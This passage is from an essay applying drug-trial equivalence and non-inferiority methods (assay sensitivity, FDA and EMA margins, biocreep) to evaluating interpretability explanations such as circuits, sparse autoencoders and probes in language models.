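| Connections, averaged gradients | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Connections, single gradient | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Random circuits | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The two methods that choose individual neurons scored highest on performance, but their circuits' outputs were over three times as far from the model's as those of the method with the smallest distance. The test set had only 50 questions, though a second set of 50 gave a similar pattern.

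Another method, uniform gradient sampling, learns which connections to keep by minimising KL divergence from the original model. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, its performance score was 0.97, compared with 2.30 for the top method, but its distance score of 0.03 was close to the best, 0.02. Ranking methods by performance alone would penalise it for finding circuits that behave like the model.

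The two scores are computed on different circuits. Mueller and colleagues build circuits for the performance score from the components with the most positive effects, and circuits for the distance score from those with the largest effects in either direction. For the indirect object task in Gemma-2 2B, the method that was best on average scored 3.20 on performance and 0.04 on distance. No single set of circuits could achieve both, because if f averages 3.2, its average distance from 1 is at least 2.2. The scores therefore rank search methods, and someone who wants to accept a particular circuit has to compute both on that circuit.

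A later competition on the same benchmark also had different leaders on performance and distance. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that a method combining several importance estimates had the strongest performance scores, while a method that discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples did especially well on distance. But the two methods were only 0.01 apart on distance for the indirect object task in both GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, and the first method scored better on both measures for multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5.

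MIB's distance score is also less demanding than KL divergence. It uses only the logits of two answers, so a circuit could shift probability among all other words without changing the score. And because the benchmark measures the distance from 1 once for each circuit size, not for each prompt, overshoots on some prompts can offset undershoots on others.

### Choosing an endpoint

The endpoint should match what the hypothesis claims. Loss suits a claim about performance, for instance that a set of components is enough to explain how well a model does at a task. Such a claim doesn't require the reduced model to repeat the original's mistakes, but the margin should still be two-sided.

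Output distance suits claims about how the model produces its outputs, including the wrong ones. It is also the better choice when there are no correct answers to compare with, or when the original model is inaccurate or overconfident, since loss and distance can then diverge widely. If only some differences between outputs matter, the researcher can group the outputs before measuring distance.

Some uses require both a loss margin and a distance margin. An engineer might want an explanation to predict what a model will do and to identify the components that make the model accurate. The models with equal loss show that a loss margin doesn't ensure good predictions. A distance margin isn't enough to identify those components, since the closest reduced model in the "yes" and "no" example was only 0.044 nats from the original but had 31 percent higher loss. In the causal scrubbing discussion,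 the Redwood researcher warned that a circuit that looks good on one metric and bad on all the others has probably been overfitted to that metric.

Requiring a hypothesis to pass both tests makes acceptance harder. If each test has 80 percent power, the chance of passing both could be as low as 60 percent. Planning for 90 percent power on each guarantees at least 80 percent overall. The two results should also stay separate, because adding them into a single score would let a better loss compensate for a greater distance. That kind of trade-off weakened the FDA's individual criterion.

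## Showing that the test could have failed

Passing an equivalence test supports a hypothesis only if a wrong hypothesis would have failed. If the inputs are easy enough or the intervention is mild enough, almost any reduced model stays close to the original in both loss and output distance. Such a test lacks what drug regulators call assay sensitivity, which they expect companies to demonstrate for their trials.

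### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

The EMA defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to detect a difference between two treatments if one exists. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) adds that the difference must have a specified size. Two drugs can perform alike because both worked or because neither did. US regulations have required companies to address this ambiguity since 1985.

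Well-run trials of treatments for depression, pain and insomnia often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. If a company compared a useless pill with a real antidepressant in a trial with this problem, both groups would improve by about the same amount, and the pill could pass an equivalence test.

Carelessness can produce the same result. In an invented example, an established drug cures 70 percent of patients, a new one cures 50 percent and a placebo 40 percent. If half the patients in each group stop taking their pills and are then cured at the placebo rate, the cure rates for the two drugs fall to 55 and 45 percent, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 10. The smaller gap makes it harder to show that the established drug is better. But with enough patients, a company could probably show that the new drug is less than 15 points worse, even though this is false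 for people who take the pills.

Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". In their extreme case, a botched randomisation gives both groups the same mixture of the two drugs, so the groups will look alike however different the drugs are.

TOST protects against random scatter, which widens the confidence interval, but not against mistakes that make the two groups look more alike. Those mistakes move the estimated difference towards zero, and a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value. A coding error could do the same to a test of a circuit. If a bug stops the ablation from taking effect, the reduced model is identical to the original, and every circuit gets a perfect score.

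### The three-arm trial

The most direct check is to add a placebo group and randomly assign patients to the new drug, the established drug or the placebo. If the established drug outperforms the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, the trial could detect a difference of that size, so a small gap between the two drugs is informative.

EMA calls this design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically, because the placebo group goes without a treatment that works. Without a placebo group, the company has to argue from earlier trials that the established drug had its usual effect in the new trial, which regulators call the constancy assumption. The earlier evidence may be weak. For example, the FDA reports that only a few of more than 30 trials of beta blockers after a heart attack showed a significant benefit. Medical care also changes, so a drug that once helped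 may add little to newer treatments. If assay sensitivity is doubtful from the start, EMA advises against running a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group.

Interpretability researchers don't have this ethical problem. Testing a hypothesis they know to be wrong takes only some extra computation, so they have little excuse for leaving this test out.

### How a test of a circuit loses sensitivity

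A test may pass a bad circuit because the inputs are too easy. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an empty circuit scores almost as well as the full model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on one variant of a task about coloured boxes. An equivalence test on those scores would pass the empty circuit unless the margin was tiny. The usual faithfulness percentage is unreliable here because it divides by the gap between the two scores, which is close to zero. Resampling alone could make two estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness differ by about 122 percentage points.

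The intervention may be too mild. In Asiaee's digit experiment, a swap probability of 0.1 means that an average trial swaps about 26 of the 256 retained units. As the probability approaches zero, the test only checks whether the pruned network classifies ordinary images as the original does. The mild test could still detect severe damage. One pruning method left a network that agreed with the original about 10 percent of the time under the stronger swaps, roughly the rate of guessing among ten digits, and it never received a 90 percent certificate under the mild swaps. However, a random choice of 256 units did receive a 90 percent certificate under the mild swaps.

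The kind of ablation also affects how sensitive the test is. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that apparently insignificant changes in method had large effects on faithfulness scores, and concluded that the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform. If the replacement activations still carry part of the answer, the circuit has less of the task to perform. Clipping a score also reduces sensitivity, because it hides overshoot.

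Asiaee's results for the indirect object task are harder to interpret because the 3-head and 13-head circuits received the same certificates. The test may be unable to distinguish a fragment of the mechanism from a fuller account, or three heads may be enough, in which case both circuits should have passed.

The three heads may be enough to carry the answer without being enough to work it out. They are name movers, which act late in the network, so the activations that Asiaee copies in from the normal prompt already contain the results of the earlier heads' work on that prompt.

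Tests that ablate everything outside the circuit are more demanding. On the same task, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that circuits of 10 to 14 nodes fell far short of full faithfulness in both models it compared. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes a similar test on a different task, which kept 67 heads and the late MLP layers and replaced the output of every other head with its average over natural text. The model's preference for the right answer fell from 1.13 nats to about −0.8, so it now favoured a wrong one, although the paper describes the circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. Neither study tested the three name movers alone, but the two results make it doubtful that three heads could do the whole task.

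Asiaee could learn more by running the same test on three randomly chosen heads, a comparison missing from the paper's main results. If random heads did equally well, the certificates would be worthless. If they recovered almost nothing, the test could at least detect a badly wrong circuit. It still might not distinguish 3 heads from 13, just as a trial that can distinguish a drug from a placebo may not distinguish it from a slightly weaker drug.

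### Random circuits and wrong hypotheses

Random circuits of the same size are the easiest control to produce. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit outperformed all 100. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) follows Shi and colleagues in using random circuits to rule out chance.

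Random circuits are easy to outscore, however. If a circuit keeps 5 percent of a network's edges, a random set of that size contains any given path of three edges only about once in 8,000 draws, so it will usually break most of the computation. These studies also rank the circuits by score without applying a pass mark to the random ones, so a circuit could outscore every random circuit on a test so lenient that the random ones would also have passed.

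A deliberately wrong hypothesis can be much closer to the one being tested. The researcher could leave out a group of heads, swap the locations of two variables, or substitute an algorithm that gives the same answers on most inputs. The researcher can also vary the size of the error, as drug companies sometimes do when they use a lower dose of the same drug as the control. For example, the researcher could drop one head from the circuit, then two, then four, and report the smallest omission that the test detects. The 24 hypotheses about the four-digit addition program formed a series of this kind.

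A hypothesis that looks wrong may turn out to be adequate, because a network with backup heads or other redundancy may not need a component that the researcher has removed from the hypothesis. The control should therefore be a hypothesis that other evidence has already shown to be false.

### The dead salmon

Another control runs the same analysis on a different network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

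*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and that researchers should run their methods on randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. If a method finds as good an explanation there as in the trained network, the finding doesn't reflect anything the network learned. With B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

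The paper's original version applied this to three experiments with probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that read information out of a network's activations. Each experiment used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. The trained network had to beat all 20 for the result to be significant at the 5 percent level.

- **Sentiment.** Probes tried to tell positive from negative film reviews using each layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in random copies of BERT.
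- **Grammar.** Probes predicted each word's part of speech. Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random copies.
- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model called Pythia-160M. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words as they enter the network. The embeddings alone explained about 12 percent of the variation in location. By the final layers, the trained model beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

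The sentiment result doesn't show that training added nothing. It is itself a failure to find a difference, and one random network that scored well by chance was enough to cause it. BERT's later layers also outperformed the random networks by a wider margin. The revised paper uses 100 random networks, so a trained network's result can still be significant if four of them beat it. The paper reports that this comparison eliminates some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects substantially smaller.

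Comparing a trained network with one whose weights are all random tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest isolates what the later layers add. Probes show only that information is present, not that the network uses it. For a circuit, the equivalent control is to run the whole search and the acceptance test on a random network. The paper cites studies in which circuit searches, and causal abstraction with its flexible maps, found explanations in random networks too.

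### Partly random autoencoders

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The encoder determines which features are active, and the decoder gives each feature a direction. The paper compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one of these parts stayed random or nearly so.

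An autoencoder whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points did about as well as a fully trained one. It scored 0.87, versus 0.90 for the fully trained one, on whether a language model could describe its features accurately, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on editing one fact without disturbing others.

This version is more than a placebo, though, because the decoder could still learn a good deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which lets them turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. With completely fixed directions, the share of variance that the autoencoder explained fell to 0.58, compared with 0.85 after full training, and the editing score fell to around 0.6, so those two measures have some sensitivity. A third measure tests how well a single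 feature identifies a concept such as sentiment. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, and in one comparison this measure gave 0.70 for both the fixed and the fully trained decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features so they could check directly which ones an autoencoder had found. When some features were much more common than others, all four kinds of autoencoder they tried explained about 71 percent of the variance, so a test based on explained variance would have given the same result for all four. But one had found 43 percent of the true features, and the other three only 7 to 9 percent.

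### Compiled networks

A compiled network offers the same advantage for circuits, because the researcher wrote the program it runs. It can serve as a positive control, where the correct hypothesis has to pass, and as a negative control, where altered versions of that hypothesis have to fail. Shi and colleagues' two compiled circuits served as positive controls by exposing the problem with exact ties.

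Compiled networks are tidier than trained ones, which often have backup components and spread a computation over many parts. A researcher who relies on compiled networks therefore has to assume that the test is equally sensitive on trained ones, just as someone who relies on earlier drug trials has to assume that a new trial is equally sensitive. Testing a wrong hypothesis about the trained network itself avoids that assumption, much as including a placebo group does in a drug trial.

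### A requirement for acceptance

A researcher who wants a hypothesis accepted should name at least one wrong hypothesis in advance and show that the test rejects it with the same inputs, interventions, endpoint and margin. The EMA similarly expects companies to plan their assessment of assay sensitivity in the trial protocol.

Failing TOST isn't enough to count as rejection here, because a hypothesis can fail for lack of data. The wrong hypothesis's whole confidence interval should lie outside the margin. The earlier loss example had 400 inputs, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a margin of 0.05. With those values, a control could turn out in three ways:

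| Control's average difference in loss | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.015 to 0.035 | The control passes, so the test is too lenient |
| 0.06 | 0.035 to 0.085 | Inconclusive |
| 0.15 | 0.125 to 0.175 | The test rejects the control |

If the controls are random circuits, the researcher should test many and report how many pass. When none of 10 pass, the true pass rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. When none of 100 pass, the limit is 3 percent.

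If a control passes, the test can't support the main hypothesis, though this doesn't prove the hypothesis false. The researcher can then try harder inputs, stronger interventions or another endpoint. The EMA similarly lets companies running equivalence trials choose patients in whom a difference would be easier to detect.

The choice of wrong hypothesis also depends on the claim being tested. For the claim that all 13 heads matter in the indirect object task, the control should be the 3-head circuit. Asiaee's test would not meet this requirement, because it certified both circuits. For the weaker claim that the name movers carry the answer, three random heads would be a sufficient control.

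## Setting the margin

A control that fails an equivalence test shows that the test can detect an error of a certain size, but the margin defines what size of error matters. To set a margin, drug regulators first estimate the benefit of the established treatment, then decide how much of that benefit a new treatment may lose. To copy the first step, interpretability researchers have to define what a model without the behaviour looks like, and their definition can change the result from a clear pass to a clear failure.

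### The FDA's two steps

The FDA's 2016 guidance defines two margins for non-inferiority trials. M1 is the whole effect of the established drug compared with a placebo, based on earlier trials. If a new drug could be worse than the established one by M1, it could have no effect. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of effect. It is set by judgement and can never be larger than M1.

One of the guidance's examples is a trial of ximelagatran, a blood thinner. The trial compared it with warfarin in people whose irregular heartbeat puts them at risk of a stroke. The calculation has four steps:

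1. Six earlier trials had compared warfarin with a placebo. Together they put the risk of a stroke or similar clot on warfarin at 0.361 times the risk on placebo, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.248 to 0.527.
2. To be cautious, the FDA used the end of the interval least favourable to warfarin. A drug that did nothing would then carry 1/0.527 = 1.898 times the risk of warfarin, so M1 is 1.898.
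3. The FDA wanted a new drug to keep at least half of warfarin's effect. Risk ratios multiply, so half the effect is a square root, and M2 is √1.898 = 1.378.
4. In the trial, the risk on ximelagatran was 1.39 times the risk on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper limit exceeded M2, so the trial failed. It also exceeded M1, so the trial didn't even show that ximelagatran was better than a placebo.

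The FDA is strict about M1, because a drug that misses it has not been shown to work. It allows some flexibility on M2. If the plan was to rule out a loss of 50 percent of the effect and the trial ruled out a loss of 52 percent, that may be enough.

Sometimes no M1 can be established. Six large trials tested whether aspirin prevents death after a heart attack. Their combined risk ratio was 0.86, but the interval ran from 0.69 to 1.08, and the largest trial found slightly more deaths on aspirin. Because aspirin may have had no effect on deaths, the FDA concludes that it can't serve as the comparator in a non-inferiority trial on that endpoint. Circuit researchers face the same problem on any task where an empty circuit scores almost as well as the full model.

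### What a model without the behaviour looks like

For a circuit, the original model corresponds to the established drug, the reduced model to the new drug, and the model with the behaviour removed to the placebo. M1 is the gap between the original model and the model with the behaviour removed, measured on the chosen endpoint. M2 is the largest part of that gap that an explanation is allowed to miss. If M2 is 10 percent of M1 and the test is two-sided, the reduced model has to recover between 90 and 110 percent of the gap.

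Researchers can measure M1 on the same inputs as the circuit, so unlike drug companies, they don't have to rely on old trials. But there are many ways to remove a behaviour from a network, and each gives a different M1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, defines loss recovered against a baseline that may use zero ablation, mean ablation or random noise.

Redwood Research's study of balanced parentheses shows how much this matters. Its baseline, the very confident model's loss on shuffled labels, was 4.30. A much simpler baseline is available. Only 26 percent of the strings were balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26 percent probability of "balanced" would have a loss of

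−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 = 0.573.

The table recalculates loss recovered with this constant guess as the baseline.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Accuracy | Recovered, shuffled labels | Recovered, constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads carry the information | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| With detail on two of the heads | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| With detail on the third head | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
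| With both | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |

The most detailed hypothesis recovers 72 percent of the loss by one measure, yet its loss is more than twice that of a constant guess. Its loss is 1.22, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.08 to 1.36, and the original model's loss is practically zero. If M2 is half of M1, as in the warfarin example, the result depends on the baseline used to set M1. With shuffled labels as the baseline, the cautious estimate of M1 is 4.06, so M2 is 2.03, well above the interval, and the hypothesis passes. With the constant guess as the baseline, M1 is 0.573, and the test rejects the hypothesis because the whole interval lies above even M1.

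The researchers agreed that they should probably have reported this comparison, but they still considered the explanation meaningful. Causal scrubbing leaves the model as confident as before, so each mistake it introduces adds a lot to the loss. They expected a simple rescaling of the scrubbed model's outputs to bring its loss well below that of a constant guess. This is plausible because the scrubbed model was right 82 percent of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" is right 74 percent of the time. A reader replied that, without a very thorough justification, nobody else should be expected to care about scores worse than a constant guess.

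The defence is reasonable if the claim is that the hypothesis captures some of the information the model uses, and the researchers could then have used loss after rescaling as their endpoint. It is weaker if the claim is that the hypothesis explains the model's loss, because rescaling would repair a defect that the hypothesis caused. When several baselines are available, the safest choice for M1 is the one closest to the original model. An explanation that does no better than a constant guess accounts poorly for the model's performance, even if it does much better than shuffled labels.

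### Loss expressed as training compute

A baseline that performs very badly also makes large drops in performance look small. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. They replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. The reconstruction recovered 98.2 percent of the loss relative to a baseline of zero ablation, which sets the activations to zero. Everything the model has computed up to that layer passes through those activations, so zeroing them ruins its predictions, and even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

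Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. They found it would take 10 percent of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.

An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose a model's loss is 1 nat above the lowest achievable value, and this excess is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. With a tenth of the compute, the excess is 10^0.05 = 1.122, so the loss rises by 0.122 nats. If zero ablation raises the loss by 6.8 nats, 0.122 nats is only 1.8 percent of that gap. A margin of 5 percent of M1 is 0.34 nats here, so a reconstruction could pass while performing like a model trained with about 1/350 of the compute.

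The EMA's draft guideline raises the same problem with drugs. If the established drug is between 10 and 16 points better than a placebo, a margin of 4 points preserves at least (10 − 4)/10 = 60 percent of the benefit. This helps ensure that the new drug has some effect, but it doesn't show that a loss of 4 points is acceptable for patients. When the established drug has a large effect, losing even a modest fraction of that effect may be unacceptable.

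Compute is easier to interpret than a percentage of an arbitrary gap, because developers know how much ten times more compute improves a model. It hasn't replaced loss recovered, which the November 2026 review still includes among its measures. Converting a loss into compute requires a series of models trained at different scales. The conversion is most natural for general text prediction, since performance on a narrow task such as finding the indirect object may not improve smoothly with scale. Someone still has to decide whether an explanation equivalent to 10 percent of the compute is good enough or whether to require 50 percent.

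### Variation between training runs

The difference between the original network and a retrained copy can serve as a baseline for noise and can also set the margin. Developers are usually happy to use either network, so a reduced model is arguably close enough if it differs from the original no more than the retrained copy does.

Suppose five training runs have losses with a standard deviation of 0.004. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 0.004 × √2 = 0.0057, and a margin of 0.011 covers 95 percent of such differences. This margin is rough because five runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which puts the margin between 0.007 and 0.032.

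A seed-based margin rewards unstable training, since the more the copies differ, the more error an explanation is allowed. It also depends on what the researcher reruns. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict a language model's errors from its activations, and measured how much information they added beyond the model's own confidence. Over 20 seeds for the probe, with GPT-2 itself unchanged, the score was 0.282 ± 0.001. In a related check, controlling for one more property of the model's output reduced the score from 0.289 to 0.211. A margin of 0.001 would have badly understated how much the result depended on the method.

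Close agreement between seeds can also be misleading. Carmichael found that probes trained on too little data from a small Qwen model gave similar scores across seeds, all indicating almost no signal, and that the scores rose with more training data.

Carmichael bases the threshold on controls instead. Random probes, probes trained on shuffled labels and probes with too little data scored around 0.15 or below, so Carmichael treats any score up to 0.15 as no detectable signal. In the main set of models, those that kept the signal scored at least 0.208, and Carmichael treats scores between the two limits as indeterminate. Readers can check the justification for the lower limit, but the justification for the upper limit is weaker because it is just the lowest score among the models that kept the signal in the same data. Neither limit establishes how strong a signal a monitoring system needs,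 so they help with M1 more than with M2.

### The decision at stake

The closest counterpart to clinical judgement is asking what the explanation is for. The Redwood Research author who admitted not knowing what the causal scrubbing scores meant thought the explanations might be good enough for alignment work or "so wrong as to be basically useless". The scores couldn't show which, because nobody had worked out how errors in an explanation would affect that work.

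In some cases the calculation is simple. Suppose a company's model files 10,000 invoices a month, and an engineer wants to use an explanation of the model to predict which ones it will misfile, so that staff can check only those. This would save $3,000 a month in checking, but each misfiled invoice that the explanation fails to flag costs $20. A total of 150 such misses would cancel the saving, so M1 is 1.5 percent of invoices. If the company wants to keep at least half the saving, M2 is 75 misses, or 0.75 percent. Even with no misses in the test, the engineer would need about 400 invoices to rule out a miss rate above 0.75 percent with 95 percent confidence.

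If each miss cost $200, M2 would be 0.075 percent for the same explanation. The margin therefore depends on how the explanation will be used, and an explanation that is accurate enough for one purpose may not be for another. This approach is harder to apply to basic research, where nobody yet knows what the explanation will be used for.

Regulators disagree about whether a new drug's other advantages justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a larger M2 if the drug has fewer serious side effects, for example, and generally wants a smaller one if treatment failure is irreversible. In its draft, the EMA doesn't let companies set a wider margin based on advantages they only expect, and advises them to demonstrate those advantages separately.

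A researcher might similarly argue that a circuit small enough for a person to understand deserves a wider margin than a large one. The EMA's approach seems better here, because a wider margin would assume that people can do more with the smaller circuit, and an experiment can test that.

### Are margins arbitrary?

M2 rests on judgement, so different people will choose different values. In *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, its response to the FDA's 2010 draft, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry called the choice of M2 subjective and predicted that companies with different advisers would arrive at different margins. The federation wanted to require only M1, because a drug tested against a placebo only has to beat the placebo. It also asked what M2 could be when the endpoint is death. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority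 Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the FDA didn't provide a new definition in the final version.

The guidance gives the critics some support. It says M2 is often half of M1 at least partly because preserving more of the effect, such as 60 percent, would require impractically large trials. But the cost of a trial has no bearing on how much loss of benefit is acceptable for a patient. The EMA considers it bad practice to choose an "arbitrary achievable margin" when no feasible trial could rule out a relevant difference. It wants companies to acknowledge instead that they can't demonstrate efficacy to the expected standard. Circuit researchers have less need for such compromises, because they can usually add more inputs easily.

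AI researchers often don't justify their thresholds, as with Asiaee's for circuits, or state no margin at all, as with the compression claims that Singh audited. Brom and Weigang (2026) were more careful in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a study of models that choose from a list of options. They wrote down many of their analyses before running them, and used a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy in their experiments on typing errors. Fixing the analysis first helps keep the results from influencing the margin, but it doesn't justify choosing 2 points over 1 or 3.

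Still, people can dispute a margin once it is stated. One example comes from the trial that compared tenecteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, with the established drug, alteplase. The FDA estimated that alteplase cut the risk of death by at least 22 percent, to 0.78 times the risk on placebo. To keep half of that benefit, tenecteplase could have at most 0.89 times the placebo risk, or 0.89/0.78 = 1.14 times the risk on alteplase. The trial's upper limit for the risk relative to alteplase was 1.104, so tenecteplase passed.

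A critic who thinks the drug should keep 60 percent of the benefit can recalculate the limit as 0.868/0.78 = 1.113, and the drug still passes. At 70 percent the limit is 1.085, and the drug fails. The critic and the FDA then know exactly what they disagree about and whether it changes the outcome. If a developer only calls a difference "negligible", nobody can check that judgement this way.

Dropping M2 wouldn't remove judgement from tests of circuits, because M1 depends on the choice of baseline. It would also set a very low bar, since an explanation could pass if it were only slightly better than no explanation.

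### Errors that add up

A margin limits only the difference between the two models being compared. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit in a replacement for the original model, for instance one that swaps some activations for an autoencoder's reconstructions. If they test the replacement against the original, but the circuit only against the replacement, both tests can pass even when the circuit differs from the original by more than either margin.

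Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.00, the replacement 2.04 and the circuit 2.08, and that sampling error is negligible. With a margin of 0.05, the replacement passes against the original and the circuit passes against the replacement. But the circuit's loss is 0.08 above the original's, so it would fail a direct test. The differences add because

(circuit − replacement) + (replacement − original) = circuit − original.

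The FDA uses the same sum to infer how a new drug compares with a placebo from how each compares with the established drug.

With a margin of m for each of k steps, the tests guarantee only that the total difference is below km. The losses may well accumulate, because a simplification often leaves out something useful. If the errors were equally likely to go in either direction, they would partly cancel, and the typical total would grow only with the square root of k. The error rate doesn't accumulate in the same way, because if the total difference is km or more, at least one step must differ by m or more, and the test for that step has at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

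Drug statisticians call this drift biocreep. If each new drug keeps half the effect of the one before it, after three generations an eighth of the original effect is left. Loss recovered also compounds. If a replacement model recovers 90 percent of the loss and a circuit recovers 90 percent of what the replacement does, measured from the same baseline, the circuit recovers 81 percent.

How fast the errors can grow depends on the endpoint:

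- **Total variation** adds at worst. Two steps of 0.1 give at most 0.2.
- **Average squared distance** can grow faster. Two steps of D give at most 4D, because it is the square roots that add.
- **KL divergence** can exceed the sum of the steps by any amount. If three models give "yes" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.087 from the first to the second and 0.154 from the second to the third. From the first to the third it is 0.511, more than twice the sum.

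In the GPT-4 example, a circuit that perfectly reproduced the model with the autoencoder in place would perform like a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. A test that compared the circuit with that modified model would not detect this loss in performance.

The best remedy is to compare the circuit directly with the original model on the same inputs. This usually takes little extra work, because researchers already have the original. If they have to test in stages, they can divide the margin among the stages. With two stages and a total margin of 0.05, each stage gets 0.025 and needs about four times as many inputs as a single test with the full margin.

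## Margins for safety claims

The FDA derives M1 from the benefit of an established treatment. A side effect has no benefit to preserve, so a safety margin has to come from a judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable. Regulators have made that judgement for fairly common harms, such as heart attacks. Safety claims about AI models often concern much rarer events, which a limit on an average difference barely constrains.

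### Heart risk from diabetes drugs

In the early 2000s, companies won approval for diabetes drugs mainly by showing that the drugs lowered blood sugar. In 2007, Nissen and Wolski pooled the trials of one such drug, rosiglitazone. *Glucocentric Drugs in Cardiovascular Disease Protection and Heart Failure* reports that they found it raised the risk of a heart attack by a factor of 1.43 (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98).

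The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) responded by requiring companies to compare heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the new drug with those in a control group. The outcome depended on the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the risk ratio:

- Below 1.3, the company generally needed no further heart trial.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require a trial after approval to bring the limit below 1.3.
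- At 1.8 or above, the company had to collect more data before applying.

The guidance gives no reason for these two numbers, but we can calculate how many events each requires. With two equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 2/√E, where E is the total number of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. If the drug is harmless, a trial with 90 percent power needs about 122 events to rule out a ratio of 1.8 and about 611 to rule out 1.3. The looser limit therefore let a drug reach patients with about a fifth of the events needed for the stricter one, while the company collected the rest.

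Meeting the threshold didn't guarantee approval. The FDA warned that an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper confidence limit below 1.8. If the upper limit were just under 1.8, the lower limit would be about 1.25, so the drug would meet the threshold even though it almost certainly raised the risk.

*New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure* reports that companies had enrolled more than 160,000 patients in these trials by about 2017. *Exposure–Response Analysis of Cardiovascular Outcome Trials With Incretin-Based Therapies* lists 11 trials of drugs from one family, with estimated ratios from 0.74 to 1.02. Four of the drugs significantly reduced the risk.

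The FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record a 10 to 9 vote in 2018 for continuing to require every new diabetes drug to rule out an unacceptable heart risk. Most members wanted to drop the two-step limits, and many would have accepted a single limit of 1.5 before approval. They also thought the endpoint was too narrow because it left out heart failure. Such an endpoint can miss a serious harm. In one trial, rosiglitazone more than doubled the risk of heart failure, with a ratio of 2.24, but the risk of other major heart events didn't differ significantly from the control group's.

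The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 guidance, noting that none of the trials had found a raised risk of events caused by blocked arteries. The draft that replaced it has no ratio limit. Instead, it asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with the drug in late-stage trials, including at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 treated for two. Companies must also include enough vulnerable patients, such as 600 with heart disease and 500 with chronic kidney disease.

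The EMA draft of 2025 sets no numerical margin either. It defines a drug's safety as non-inferior if the drug does not increase the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount compared with another drug, a placebo or no treatment. The margin should be justified clinically, for example by how large an increase in risk is acceptable. When the comparison is with another drug, EMA usually wants that drug to be the best treatment available, which prevents a company from passing by matching a dangerous drug.

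### Why an average margin misses rare behaviour

A reduced model can pass an equivalence test based on average KL divergence while missing a rare harmful behaviour. Suppose a language model behaves normally except on one input in 10,000, where it is almost certain to give a harmful answer. A reduced model that omits this behaviour gives that answer a probability of only 1 in 22,000 on the same input. The KL divergence on that input is ln 22,000, or about 10 nats, but it adds only 10/10,000 = 0.001 nats to the average, so the reduced model could pass with a margin of 0.02 nats. A test on 1,000 random inputs would also have a 90 percent chance of not including the harmful case.

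Tightening the margin doesn't help much. Pinsker's inequality uses KL divergence to limit how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions. It guarantees a difference of at most one in a million only when the average KL is at most 2 × (10⁻⁶)² = 2 × 10⁻¹² nats.

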